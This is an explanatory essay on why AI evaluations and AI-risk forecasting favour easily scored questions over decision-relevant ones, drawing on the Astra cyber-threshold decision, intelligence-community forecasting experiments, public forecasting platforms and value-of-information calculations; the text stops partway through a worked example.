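# Why AI evaluations and risk forecasts favour easy-to-score questions over decision-relevant ones

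## What makes a question useful for a decision

People who test AI models choose which tasks to set, and people who forecast AI risks choose which future events to put a probability on. Neither group has the time or money to ask everything, and some questions are far easier to settle than others. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in minutes, but finding out whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon takes months of expert work, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century may not be known for decades. Forecasting researchers describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. It matters because companies and governments act on the answers, and a precise answer to an easy question may not help them decide what to do.

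In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide how and how soon to release a model called Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards when a model's dangerous abilities reach set thresholds, the upper of which is called Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

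Two of OpenAI's tests bore on that decision in very different ways. One was ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can build attacks from publicly known flaws. Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the other, led by security experts, the model faced a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited flaws in both that nobody had known about. The threshold concerns unknown flaws, so the experts' result bears on it directly. The perfect score bears on it only at one remove, since a model might be superb at exploiting flaws that someone else has described and still be poor at finding new ones. The score was also suspect. OpenAI feared contamination, meaning that the model had met the test's material during training, and built a fresh version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. (In that run Astra happened to find and use two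 unknown flaws, so a test of one ability produced evidence about another.)

OpenAI weighed all of this together to decide whether Astra met the Critical threshold. On August 7 it could say only that it could not rule this out, but that was enough for it to pause internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. On September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. Whether Astra met the threshold was a decision-relevant question because at least one possible answer would change what a named decision-maker, in this case OpenAI, does.

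### Benchmarks, forecasts and scores

ExploitBench is a benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A safety evaluation is any test of whether a model can or would do something dangerous, meant to inform how its developer releases it. It may rely on a benchmark, on experts, or on an uplift trial, in which researchers compare people working with an AI model to people working without it.

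Nearly all such tests use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what one wants to know. For example, a test might use a model's ability to exploit known flaws as a proxy for its ability to attack real systems. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. A benchmark with good construct validity can still stop being useful once it is saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

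Automated benchmarks are understandably popular. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation but may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. However, scores that are easy to produce can still be disputed. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

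A forecasting question can be easy to score and still reveal little about what the asker wanted to know. Forecasters estimate the probability of a future event, and the question's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding afterwards whether it happened. Good criteria are hard to write. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who forecast technical developments, collects ways in which they fail. One example, adapted from a real tournament, is whether an incident will kill anyone in the South China Sea, a politically contested stretch of water. A fatal accident between a battleship and a fishing boat would count as a yes, although the people asking were interested in conflict. Another example is how efficiently the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 will learn in 2020. The answer depends on whether OpenAI chooses to build a new player, so a sensible forecaster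 studies the company's plans and ignores the technology. Similarly, the date when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs can be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a handful of odd jobs are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

The usual mark for a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

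Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens and 20% to one that does not. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so the score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. But the formula has no term for how much a question matters, so a good forecast of a football match improves the average as much as an equally good forecast of a pandemic.

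### Scorable, uncontroversial and decision-relevant

A question is scorable if someone can mark its answer right or wrong easily, soon and without dispute. It is uncontroversial if nobody with influence would prefer to leave it unasked. A typical benchmark item is both and a typical policy question is neither, but a question can have one property without the other. Whether a ministry will miss its own published deadline for AI rules is easy to score, though the question may be very unwelcome in that ministry. Whether AI will be important to the economy is uncontroversial but impossible to score. Neither property makes a question decision-relevant. For example, the number of exam questions a model gets right is both scorable and uncontroversial, but it is decision-relevant only if someone would do something different at a different score.

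The remedy depends on why testers avoid a question. Better measurement may help if they cannot score the answer, but it could make them keener to avoid the question if they fear the answer would embarrass whoever pays for the test.

A question can also be useful for many decisions other than whether to stop a release. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, hold that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, but that not every one needs to settle a launch. A test of one debugging skill can lead an engineer to fix a weakness in a coding tool, even if the weakness is too rare or too mild to hold the product back. A test for a rare and damaging failure may be enough to block a launch by itself. Companies also run some experiments that will not lead to a launch whatever the result, in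 order to learn something for later use. Since almost any test might teach somebody something, this last purpose can be too easy to claim unless the evaluator names the decision-maker and the action the result could inform.

### The value of information

Decision theory offers a way to put a number on all this. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if an answer is known first. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to work by Robert Schlaifer, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard between 1959 and 1967. In symbols:

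$$V = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where $a$ is an action, $U$ its payoff and $y$ the answer. The first term is the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the answer, averaged over the answers that might come back. The second is the expected payoff of the best action without it. (Some forecasting studies use the same phrase for how far an answer would shift beliefs, which is a different quantity.)

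Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Release has a value of +10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, while delay has a value of 0. Without a test, the expected value of release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so delay is better. Release is better only if the probability of danger drops below 10/110, or about 9.1%.

Now suppose the developer has a noisy test that flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. The chance that a model is safe and gets a clear result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance that it is dangerous and gets a clear result is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After a clear result, the probability of danger is 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%, so the developer releases. Averaged over all cases, this gains 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 and loses 0.02 × 100 = 2. After an alarm, the probability of danger is 30.8%, so the developer delays, which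 yields 0. The test is therefore worth 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, since the developer would get 0 without it. A flawless test would be worth 9, so this fairly mediocre one provides more than half of that value.

A second test flags 55% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, so its result should not change what the developer does.

| | 80% detection, 20% false alarms | 55% detection, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
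| Probability of danger after an alarm | 30.8% | 10.9% |
| Probability of danger after a clear result | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Best action after an alarm | Delay | Delay |
| Best action after a clear result | Release | Delay (release only ties) |
| Value of the test | 5.2 | 0 |

A clear result on the weaker test moves belief exactly to the break-even point, where release has an expected payoff of 0, so no result makes release better than delay. Even if the test were quick, automatic and indisputably scored, it would be worth nothing, or less than nothing after counting its cost.

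Medical researchers have worked out the same logic in detail. *DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 paper on choosing laboratory tests, states that, before costs, a test has positive value only if at least one possible result changes the action. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* calculates a test's value from its detection and false-alarm rates. If we treat a dangerous model as the disease and delay as the therapy, the paper's formula gives the developer's noisy test a value of 5.2.

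*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains when a test is worth doing. Without a test, a clinician in rural Burkina Faso has one threshold, the probability of malaria above which treatment makes sense. With a test, there are two thresholds. The clinician should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The developer's noisy test also has such a range. If the initial probability of danger is below about 2.4%, the developer should release even after an alarm, and if it is above about 28.6%, the developer should delay even after a clear result. The same test is therefore worth 5.2 at a probability of 10% but nothing at 1% or 50%. A question's relevance to a decision depends on the situation as much as on the question itself.

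For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Benchmark scores informed negative decisions more often than positive ones. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not secure one. A benchmark used this way is valuable as long as a low score is a real possibility. Once saturation makes a high score nearly certain, the result is very unlikely to change the decision, even though the scoring still works as well as before.

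A forecast's accuracy can also differ from its value for a decision. Given the developer's payoffs, an 8% probability of danger favours release and a 12% probability favours delay. Yet if the model turns out safe, the squared errors of these two forecasts are almost the same, at 0.006 and 0.014. Forecasts of 40% and 80% would get very different scores, even though both favour delay.

Real developers do not know their payoffs this precisely, and informed people's estimates of the harm from releasing a dangerous model could easily differ by a factor of ten. The calculation is perhaps most useful because anyone attempting it must first write down which result would lead to which action.

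### Why scoring is still worth having

If nobody can score a question, forecasters can't learn from their answers to it, however relevant it is. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls rapid feedback on accuracy a prerequisite for learning, so someone who gives probabilities only for events in 2070 will go decades without the feedback they need to improve.

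Scoring also reveals errors by people whom others have reason to trust. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that seasoned political experts had trouble predicting world events better than random guessing and tended to be overconfident. Nobody could have established that from their essays. The same review describes a tournament that the Norwegian Research Defence Establishment ran from 2017, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions over three years. The best forecasters outscored defence researchers who could read classified material. Anyone could enter, including members of the armed forces, so the winners may not have been outsiders. The tournament took less than half of one researcher's annual work, most of it spent writing the questions.

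A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. It has less room to do so if it has written down in advance what would count as dangerous. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before it had a model near the Critical level, which gives some protection. But the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone at the company still has to judge how many systems are enough to meet it.

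Karger and colleagues would manage the trade-off with a portfolio of questions, some rigorously resolvable but of uncertain relevance and others clearly relevant but hard to resolve. A common way to connect the two kinds is to use a short-term proxy for a long-term outcome. Chou and colleagues warn that such proxies need validation, because a product change that affects the proxy may not affect the outcome, even if the two were correlated in past experiments.

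### What would count as drift

Drift is a gradual shift in the questions people ask, away from decision-relevant ones and towards scorable or uncontroversial ones. The best evidence for it would come from sorting an institution's questions from several different years by the same rules and finding that the share some decision-maker could have acted on had fallen.

A gap at a single date between the questions people ask and the ones decision-makers need is weaker evidence of drift, because it could also arise if the questions had never been relevant or if needs had changed while the questions stayed the same. Hardy and colleagues found such a gap in their interviews. Academics generally thought public benchmarks suitable for measuring research progress, while people in product and policy work often found benchmarks, including ones they had built themselves, inadequate for substantive decisions.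 The sample was small, entirely in the United States, and partly recruited through participants' contacts. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues more broadly that organisations adopting AI lack evidence about what happens once a system is in use because evaluators still concentrate on what models can do. Neither work compares today's questions with earlier ones.

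Even a real change over time could have an innocent cause. A question that once mattered can stop mattering because models saturate a benchmark or forecasters come to agree on an answer. But if testers and forecasters repeatedly replace such questions with new ones that are just as easy to score, while a decision-maker's known needs go unmet, drift towards easy-to-score questions becomes the more likely explanation.

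## Forecasting in the US intelligence community, 2010 to 2020

Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies paid for two large experiments in scored forecasting, and their analysts made almost no use of the results. One explanation is that the organisers asked questions they could score instead of questions officials needed answered. Some evidence supports this, but people who knew the programmes also blamed several other things.

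The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers competed to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts of world events. They used prediction polls, in which each participant states a probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the methods of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The project trained forecasters to resist common biases and to use base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. It found that people forecast better in teams. It also wrote an algorithm that identified the most accurate participants, or "superforecasters", and gave their answers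 more weight. For example, if four people say 50% and a fifth says 80%, the plain average is 56%. If the fifth has an excellent record and counts three times as much as each of the others, the average rises to 63%.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade contracts on future events. Suppose a contract pays 1 point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and its price is 0.60. Someone who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 0.15 points by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. The price is therefore a running estimate of what the crowd believes. The market used points to avoid the conflicts of interest that money might create. (Controversy over betting on such events had killed the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market in 2003.)

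### What the organisers required of a question

IARPA set the tournament's questions. Most ran for less than a year, so that forecasters could learn how they had done before the programme ended. The outcome had to be uncertain beforehand, since a question that everyone gets right does not help to distinguish good teams from bad ones, and clear enough afterwards that nobody would dispute it.

The market's questions were similar. A study of the market gives a made-up example, written in the style of real intelligence reports, of how these requirements could change a question. In the example report, Country X faces a greater risk of widespread internal violence over the next year because one group may confront another group's militia. The market's question is whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before a given date. "Lethal" means at least 100 deaths within a week, including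 at least ten on each side, and a major news source must confirm it. Anyone can settle this question from the news, but an official planning an evacuation might care just as much about 90 deaths in a week, or 300 spread over two months.

Questions could be settled without this much precision. The same study included 28 questions with looser wording, such as whether elements of one group would "seek to confront" the other's militia. The market's administrators settled all 28 using their own judgement. But nobody checked whether a second judge would have settled them the same way, so they may have been less scorable than they looked.

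Samotin and colleagues describe no agency rule against questions about American policy, and nobody they quote complains of one. Such a rule could have excluded many of the most useful questions. ACE's stated aims included conditional probabilities, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). A conditional forecast can estimate what will happen if a government takes a particular step, which is often what an official most wants to know. For example, it can estimate whether new sanctions would make a North Korean weapons test less likely, which a plain forecast of whether North Korea will test a weapon does not show.

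IARPA still had good reasons for its rules. It wanted to find out which forecasting methods worked, so it needed scores that the losing teams could not dispute. The questions were relevant to a research manager's decisions, even if no diplomat could act on the answers. They were also designed to be scorable from the start, so the tournament shows a gap between scorable and decision-relevant questions, but not a drift towards scorable questions over time.

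### How accurate the forecasts were

Ciocca and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified prediction market by 25–30%, even though the project recruited from the general public and the market's traders could read secret material. But the figure comes from an interview with Tetlock, who had an interest in the result. The two systems also used different methods, so the comparison cannot show how much access to secret material helped the traders.

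Officials already had written reports from analysts, so comparing the market with those reports is more useful. Stastny and Lehner did this in 2018. They turned statements from 41 highly regarded reports, covering more than 30 regions, into 99 forecasting questions, and traders forecast the answers on the market. Since the reports gave their forecasts in words, the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate the probability that each report implied. Between one and four of the five gave an estimate for each question.

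If we count an event that happens as 100% and one that does not as 0%, the market's forecasts were off by an average of 30 percentage points and the readers' estimates by 42. The market had newer information, because its administrators posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers took recent events into account, their average error fell only to 39 points, so newer information probably explains little of the gap.

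Neither source was very reliable. The market gave 15 events a probability of around 70%, and only four of them happened. Readers' estimates for the reports were around 70% in 24 cases, and the event happened in eight. These samples are small, but an official who trusted either set of forecasts would have expected far more upheaval than there was.

The psychologist David Mandel argued that the study had in effect compared the market with the five analysts who read the reports, rather than with the reports themselves. Each analyst gave a personal forecast before opening the report, and people find it hard to put aside a number they have just written down. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the analysts' own forecasts and the forecasts they attributed to the reports. Analysts who were better forecasters also tended to attribute better forecasts to the reports.

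The forecasts those five made alone were about as accurate as the market's, so there was little sign that the crowd had added anything. Mandel also pointed out that traders could choose which questions to answer and when, whereas analysts usually work on assigned topics to someone else's deadline. A fairer test would give the same questions directly to analysts and to the market. Mandel thought that without such a test, the study neither established nor ruled out a benefit from prediction markets.

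The study provides good evidence that the reports were vague. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates of the report's implied probability differed by at least 50 percentage points. The readers' own beliefs may well have caused the disagreement, but only because the wording could be read in different ways.

It also suggests that the reports were useful in a way the scoring missed. In 37 cases, a reader revised a personal forecast in the opposite direction to the one the report seemed to imply, and in 32 of them the revision improved the forecast. Stastny and Lehner explain that readers learned from the reports' analysis of causes and used it to reach a different conclusion. Only the reports' forecasts were scored, although the analysis may have been more useful.

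### What the agencies did with the forecasts

About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market, but one official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it in its lifetime. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the market had little influence. The tournament had no more influence than the market. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into a finished report.

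No office wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, a senior analytic body, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a mature system was outside their mandate, which was to research and develop new techniques. Funding for the market expired in 2020.

### Explanations from 25 officials

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022 to find out why the forecasts had so little effect. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in roles ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The main interview question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent. The researchers sorted the answers under five explanations drawn in advance from earlier scholarship, and one answer could count towards several.

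| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Typical points |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no professional incentive to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a numerical probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts and officials knew too little about the platforms' track record |
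| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People did not trust an unfamiliar method |

The five explanations did not include badly chosen questions. The closest complaints came under lack of interest. One interviewee said that advocates of forecasting concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" instead of questions relevant to policy, and that their tools were designed to make analysis more accurate rather than more useful. Another found the market's forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant.

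However, the same heading includes people who saw little use in precise probabilities on any subject. One said that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Better questions would not have satisfied this person, so 56% is not the share of interviewees who thought the questions were wrong. The objection is too sweeping, since a change from 8% to 12% reversed the AI developer's decision in the earlier example.

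The officials also described reasons to avoid the market that were unrelated to its questions. It gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior analyst's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. Numerical forecasts would also leave a record of who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without a proper job. Many interviewees thought a powerful supporter could have overcome this reluctance, for instance a senior official who asked to see the crowd's forecast in each report.

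Samotin and colleagues treat doubts about whether the tools worked as a failure to appreciate tools that did. Mandel's objections make some of those doubts seem reasonable. An analyst who asked for proof that the market was better than ordinary reports would have had to rely on a disputed study, published only two years before the funding ran out.

The interviewees differed on how to improve the questions. Two wanted to take them from the National Security Strategy or from requests by the National Security Council, which advises the president. This would have tied the questions to what policymakers were working on. Another wanted short-term questions so that analysts could see results quickly. Such questions would have been easier to score but perhaps less useful.

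The percentages are only a rough guide, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and 25 people may all be mistaken about why something failed. Still, a complaint can be correct even if few people make it, and one other finding supports the complaint about questions. Ciocca and colleagues, who drew on at least some of the same interviews, report that most of the experts preferred percentages to phrases like "moderately likely". If officials like numbers but ignored the ones they were given, perhaps they were not very interested in the events being forecast.

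Ciocca and colleagues emphasise how research moves into everyday use. Some of the programmes advanced the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind, and did not invest enough in communicating with potential users. Many defence technologies fail at the same stage, because researchers stop funding them before they are mature enough to adopt. On this account, the choice of questions was partly a result of not having a clear user, since a team that does not know who will use its forecasts can hardly ask about that person's decisions.

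### Longer questions in Norway, and a British successor

Scorable questions need not be short-term. In the Norwegian defence research tournament, questions ran for an average of 521 days, or about 17 months. This let the organisers ask about slower developments, but forecasters waited longer to find out how they had done. Even 17 months is short compared with the life of a warship, and Tetlock has since redesigned tournaments for much longer horizons. A longer horizon does not by itself make a question relevant to a decision. A defence ministry with a fuel contract to sign may find a forecast of next year's fuel prices more useful than a forecast of the balance of power in 2040.

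Britain's government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Its creators wanted to improve intelligence analysis, especially long-range forecasts about events that get less attention because of the current crisis, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes participants forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date, how much Arctic sea ice would retreat and how far covid infections would fall, and reports that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts in the platform's first year.

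Cosmic Bazaar had a permanent sponsor, which the American market lacked. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads on analytic standards across the British government, was in charge of it. In 2022, Ciocca and colleagues described it as a success that showed what American agencies might achieve. INFER (2023), a platform that supports the US government, announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters the same set of science and technology questions and compare the results. By then Cosmic Bazaar involved about 2,000 people.

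Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, though its forecasting work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. Ingber reports this in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries*, based on an interview with Adam Siegel, whose company wrote forecasting software for the US Director of National Intelligence's office. The British government was still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a software supplier to help answer "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment", in a notice that did not mention Cosmic Bazaar. Governments end programmes for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence about the quality of the questions, but it suggests that a sponsor and thousands of forecasts are not enough to make a platform last.

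### The Swift Centre's critique

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a 2026 piece by the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which runs forecasting workshops for governments and AI companies, puts much of the blame on forecasters. It argues that they spend weeks on the exact wording of resolution criteria and far less time on what organisations have to decide. Senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, so forecasters give them precise probabilities for questions they have not asked. People who build AI forecasting tools had also told the director, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, that once the tools worked fairly well, users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

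The essay also argues that decision-makers gain little from small improvements in accuracy, and that numbers are useful mainly because they expose disagreement. For example, two colleagues may both call an event likely and then discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Explaining the difference can lead to better advice, even if the final document contains no forecast.

This is testimony from someone with long experience of the British civil service, and it fits what some of the American interviewees said. But the essay does not count how many questions were irrelevant or trace any decision that suffered. Its author also has a stake in the argument, and complains that funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research while people who trained officials struggled to get support. (The essay concedes that this part may sound resentful.)

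According to the essay, a minister's office that sees a raw percentage in a briefing will probably send the document back as too technical. This also weakens the essay's case against the questions, because even the answer to a perfectly chosen question might not reach the minister. Forecasters would have to change how they present their work as well as what they ask.

The essay may also undervalue accuracy. A gap of 40 percentage points between two colleagues shows that they disagree but not whom to believe, which a record of past scores can help decide. The essay was entered for a prize whose organiser had helped create the forecasting site Manifold. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the organiser wrote that any forecasting platform needs a culture that values accuracy, but admitted having seen a tension between making a satisfying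 game for traders and providing useful information to the people who ask the questions.

Jason Matheny, who presented the ACE programme to prospective teams in 2010 and later ran the RAND Corporation, has made a much stronger claim for the value of accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes him as saying that forecasting strategies even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. He could be right about forecasts of whether a war will achieve its aims, provided that leaders would act on them, but it does not follow that the same gain in accuracy about Arctic sea ice would be worth anything to those leaders.

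Some recent projects have let the intended users help choose the questions. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a tournament whose organisers met policy partners several times to discuss their needs, then put two to four questions on each theme to an average of 100 forecasters. Ingber reports that the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank, runs workshops in which government participants discuss a broad strategic problem, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank, and identify indicators that become forecasting questions. Ukrainian officials pose questions on Glimt, a Swedish public forecasting site, and Siegel told Ingber that the forecasts go into some of Kyiv's open-source intelligence analysis. That is more use than most of the American forecasts got, although it does not amount to changing a decision.

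## AI risk questions on public forecasting platforms

On public forecasting websites, users write many of the questions and choose which ones to answer. The sites tend to reward questions that are popular and easy to settle, whether or not anyone plans to act on the answers. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried a slower way of finding questions about AI risk, which is to interview experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight forecasters judged the questions from these interviews far more informative than the popular ones.

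### How questions reach the platforms

Anyone can submit a question to Metaculus, where people forecast mainly for points. Volunteer moderators elected by users then review it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for resolution criteria that leave little room for argument and a topic that will interest at least some other users. The site generally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they consider it important enough to justify the effort.

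The guidelines also recommend Tetlock's test of whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you for certain if the event happened. One question that does not clearly pass is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. Metaculus concedes that the answer would be great to know, but it is hard to define an AI's goal or tell one type of goal from another. It advises replacing such a question with several specific, testable ones. Their answers can be scored, but they may miss whatever made the original question worth asking.

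Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for two moderators or staff members to review controversial subjects carefully, which adds a small hurdle. Neither document rules out questions about AI catastrophe. Metaculus lists AI and forecasts more than ten years ahead among its main interests. It asks writers to explain why a question is interesting or important, but not to name anyone who would use the answer.

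On Manifold, anyone can create a market about any question, and people trade in a play currency called mana. The creator pays mana to start the market, and this goes into a pool that lets users trade with one another. According to Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?*, a bonus for each new trader helps offset this cost.

Manifold has also paid successful creators in dollars. *Above the Fold Partner Program Dev Insights* describes a past scheme that paid creators 10 cents for each trader on a market, a dollar for each new user they brought in, and $10 if that user came back to trade on five days. Markets with fewer than 20 traders did not count. The scheme's designer wanted to encourage more thoughtful questions and hoped the threshold would discourage spam. But the trader payments depended on how many people traded, regardless of who they were. A market with 1,000 traders earned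 its creator $100, while one with 15 traders earned nothing, even if they included a government minister. *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (2025) proposes varying the bonuses according to a market's topic and how well its creator manages it.

Points can have a similar effect on forecasters. If a leaderboard gives every question about the same weight, the easiest way to climb it is to make quick forecasts on many questions that resolve soon. One keen Metaculus forecaster did this for several months, then decided that careful work on a few important questions would have been better.

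Forecasting contests also require questions to resolve by a deadline. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for 2026 questions, asks for objective outcomes that everyone will know by the end of the year. It suggests replacing "Will Congress do a good job?" with a question about whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1. A year-end deadline is sensible for a yearly contest, but it excludes most questions about the long-term effects of AI.

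Real money does not seem to produce better questions. In an analysis for the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus examined about 194,000 markets on the large betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket and classed only 6,797 as potentially useful. Sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. A few dozen markets, with $25 million in bets, were about which company would have the best AI model on a certain date. Some of those on Kalshi covered a single week and relied on a ranking based on users' votes. The author could not imagine anyone learning much from these markets about which AI supplier to choose or how to regulate AI. The author now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, and another analyst might class more markets as useful, but sport's share of Kalshi's trading does not depend on that judgement.

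Platforms can also work with a particular user of their forecasts. Metaculus has run a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One question was whether a Chinese firm would order a large number of American chips. A think tank's research is still a step away from a decision, but the institute had a use for the answers.

### From interviews to 75 questions

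McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. The researchers found the experts through their own funders and contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers included the superforecasters partly to get ideas from people who thought the risk was lower.

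The method takes its name from a diagram in which each event makes a final outcome more or less likely. Here the outcome was extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. Interviewees estimated its probability, then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best of these and said what their estimate would be if it happened. They usually repeated this for 2050 and 2070, although people who expected fast progress in AI could choose earlier years. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

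Interviewees did not have to write resolution criteria, because a separate team did so afterwards. The team looked for wording that captured the expert's idea, was practical to resolve and did not overload forecasters. For example, one expert imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of control over some important part of their lives, followed by an inadequate response. The final question replaced this with a list of events, any one of which would be enough if it happened by 2030. The events included AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, and preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This version is much easier to score, but it no longer requires the response to be inadequate.

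The team produced 75 questions this way. Some still needed a panel of experts to settle them, including one on whether it would soon be feasible to make a pathogen that could threaten human extinction.

### Value of information as a change in belief

The researchers wanted to know how much each answer would tell someone about extinction. They called their measure the value of information, but it measures changed beliefs and not better decisions. Let $U$ be extinction by 2100 and $c$ the event in the question. The measure is:

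$$V = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

Here $\neg c$ means that the event does not happen, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability $p'$ is from an old one $p$:

$$D(p'\,\|\,p) = p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

A question's value is the average change in belief over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's view therefore has a low value if that person thinks the event is almost impossible.

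People who are already nearly certain have little left to learn, so their values are always small. To compare them with others, the researchers divided each value by the most that person could possibly learn, which is the uncertainty in their original forecast:

$$\text{Percentage of maximum} = 100 \times \frac{V}{H(P(U))}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A question that would settle the matter completely scores 100%, and one that would change nothing scores 0%.

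One superforecaster's answers to the question about people losing access to assets or elections show how this works. This person put extinction at 0.1% and the event at 0.5%, but would raise the estimate of extinction to 10% if the event happened. If it did not happen, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% for the figures to be consistent:

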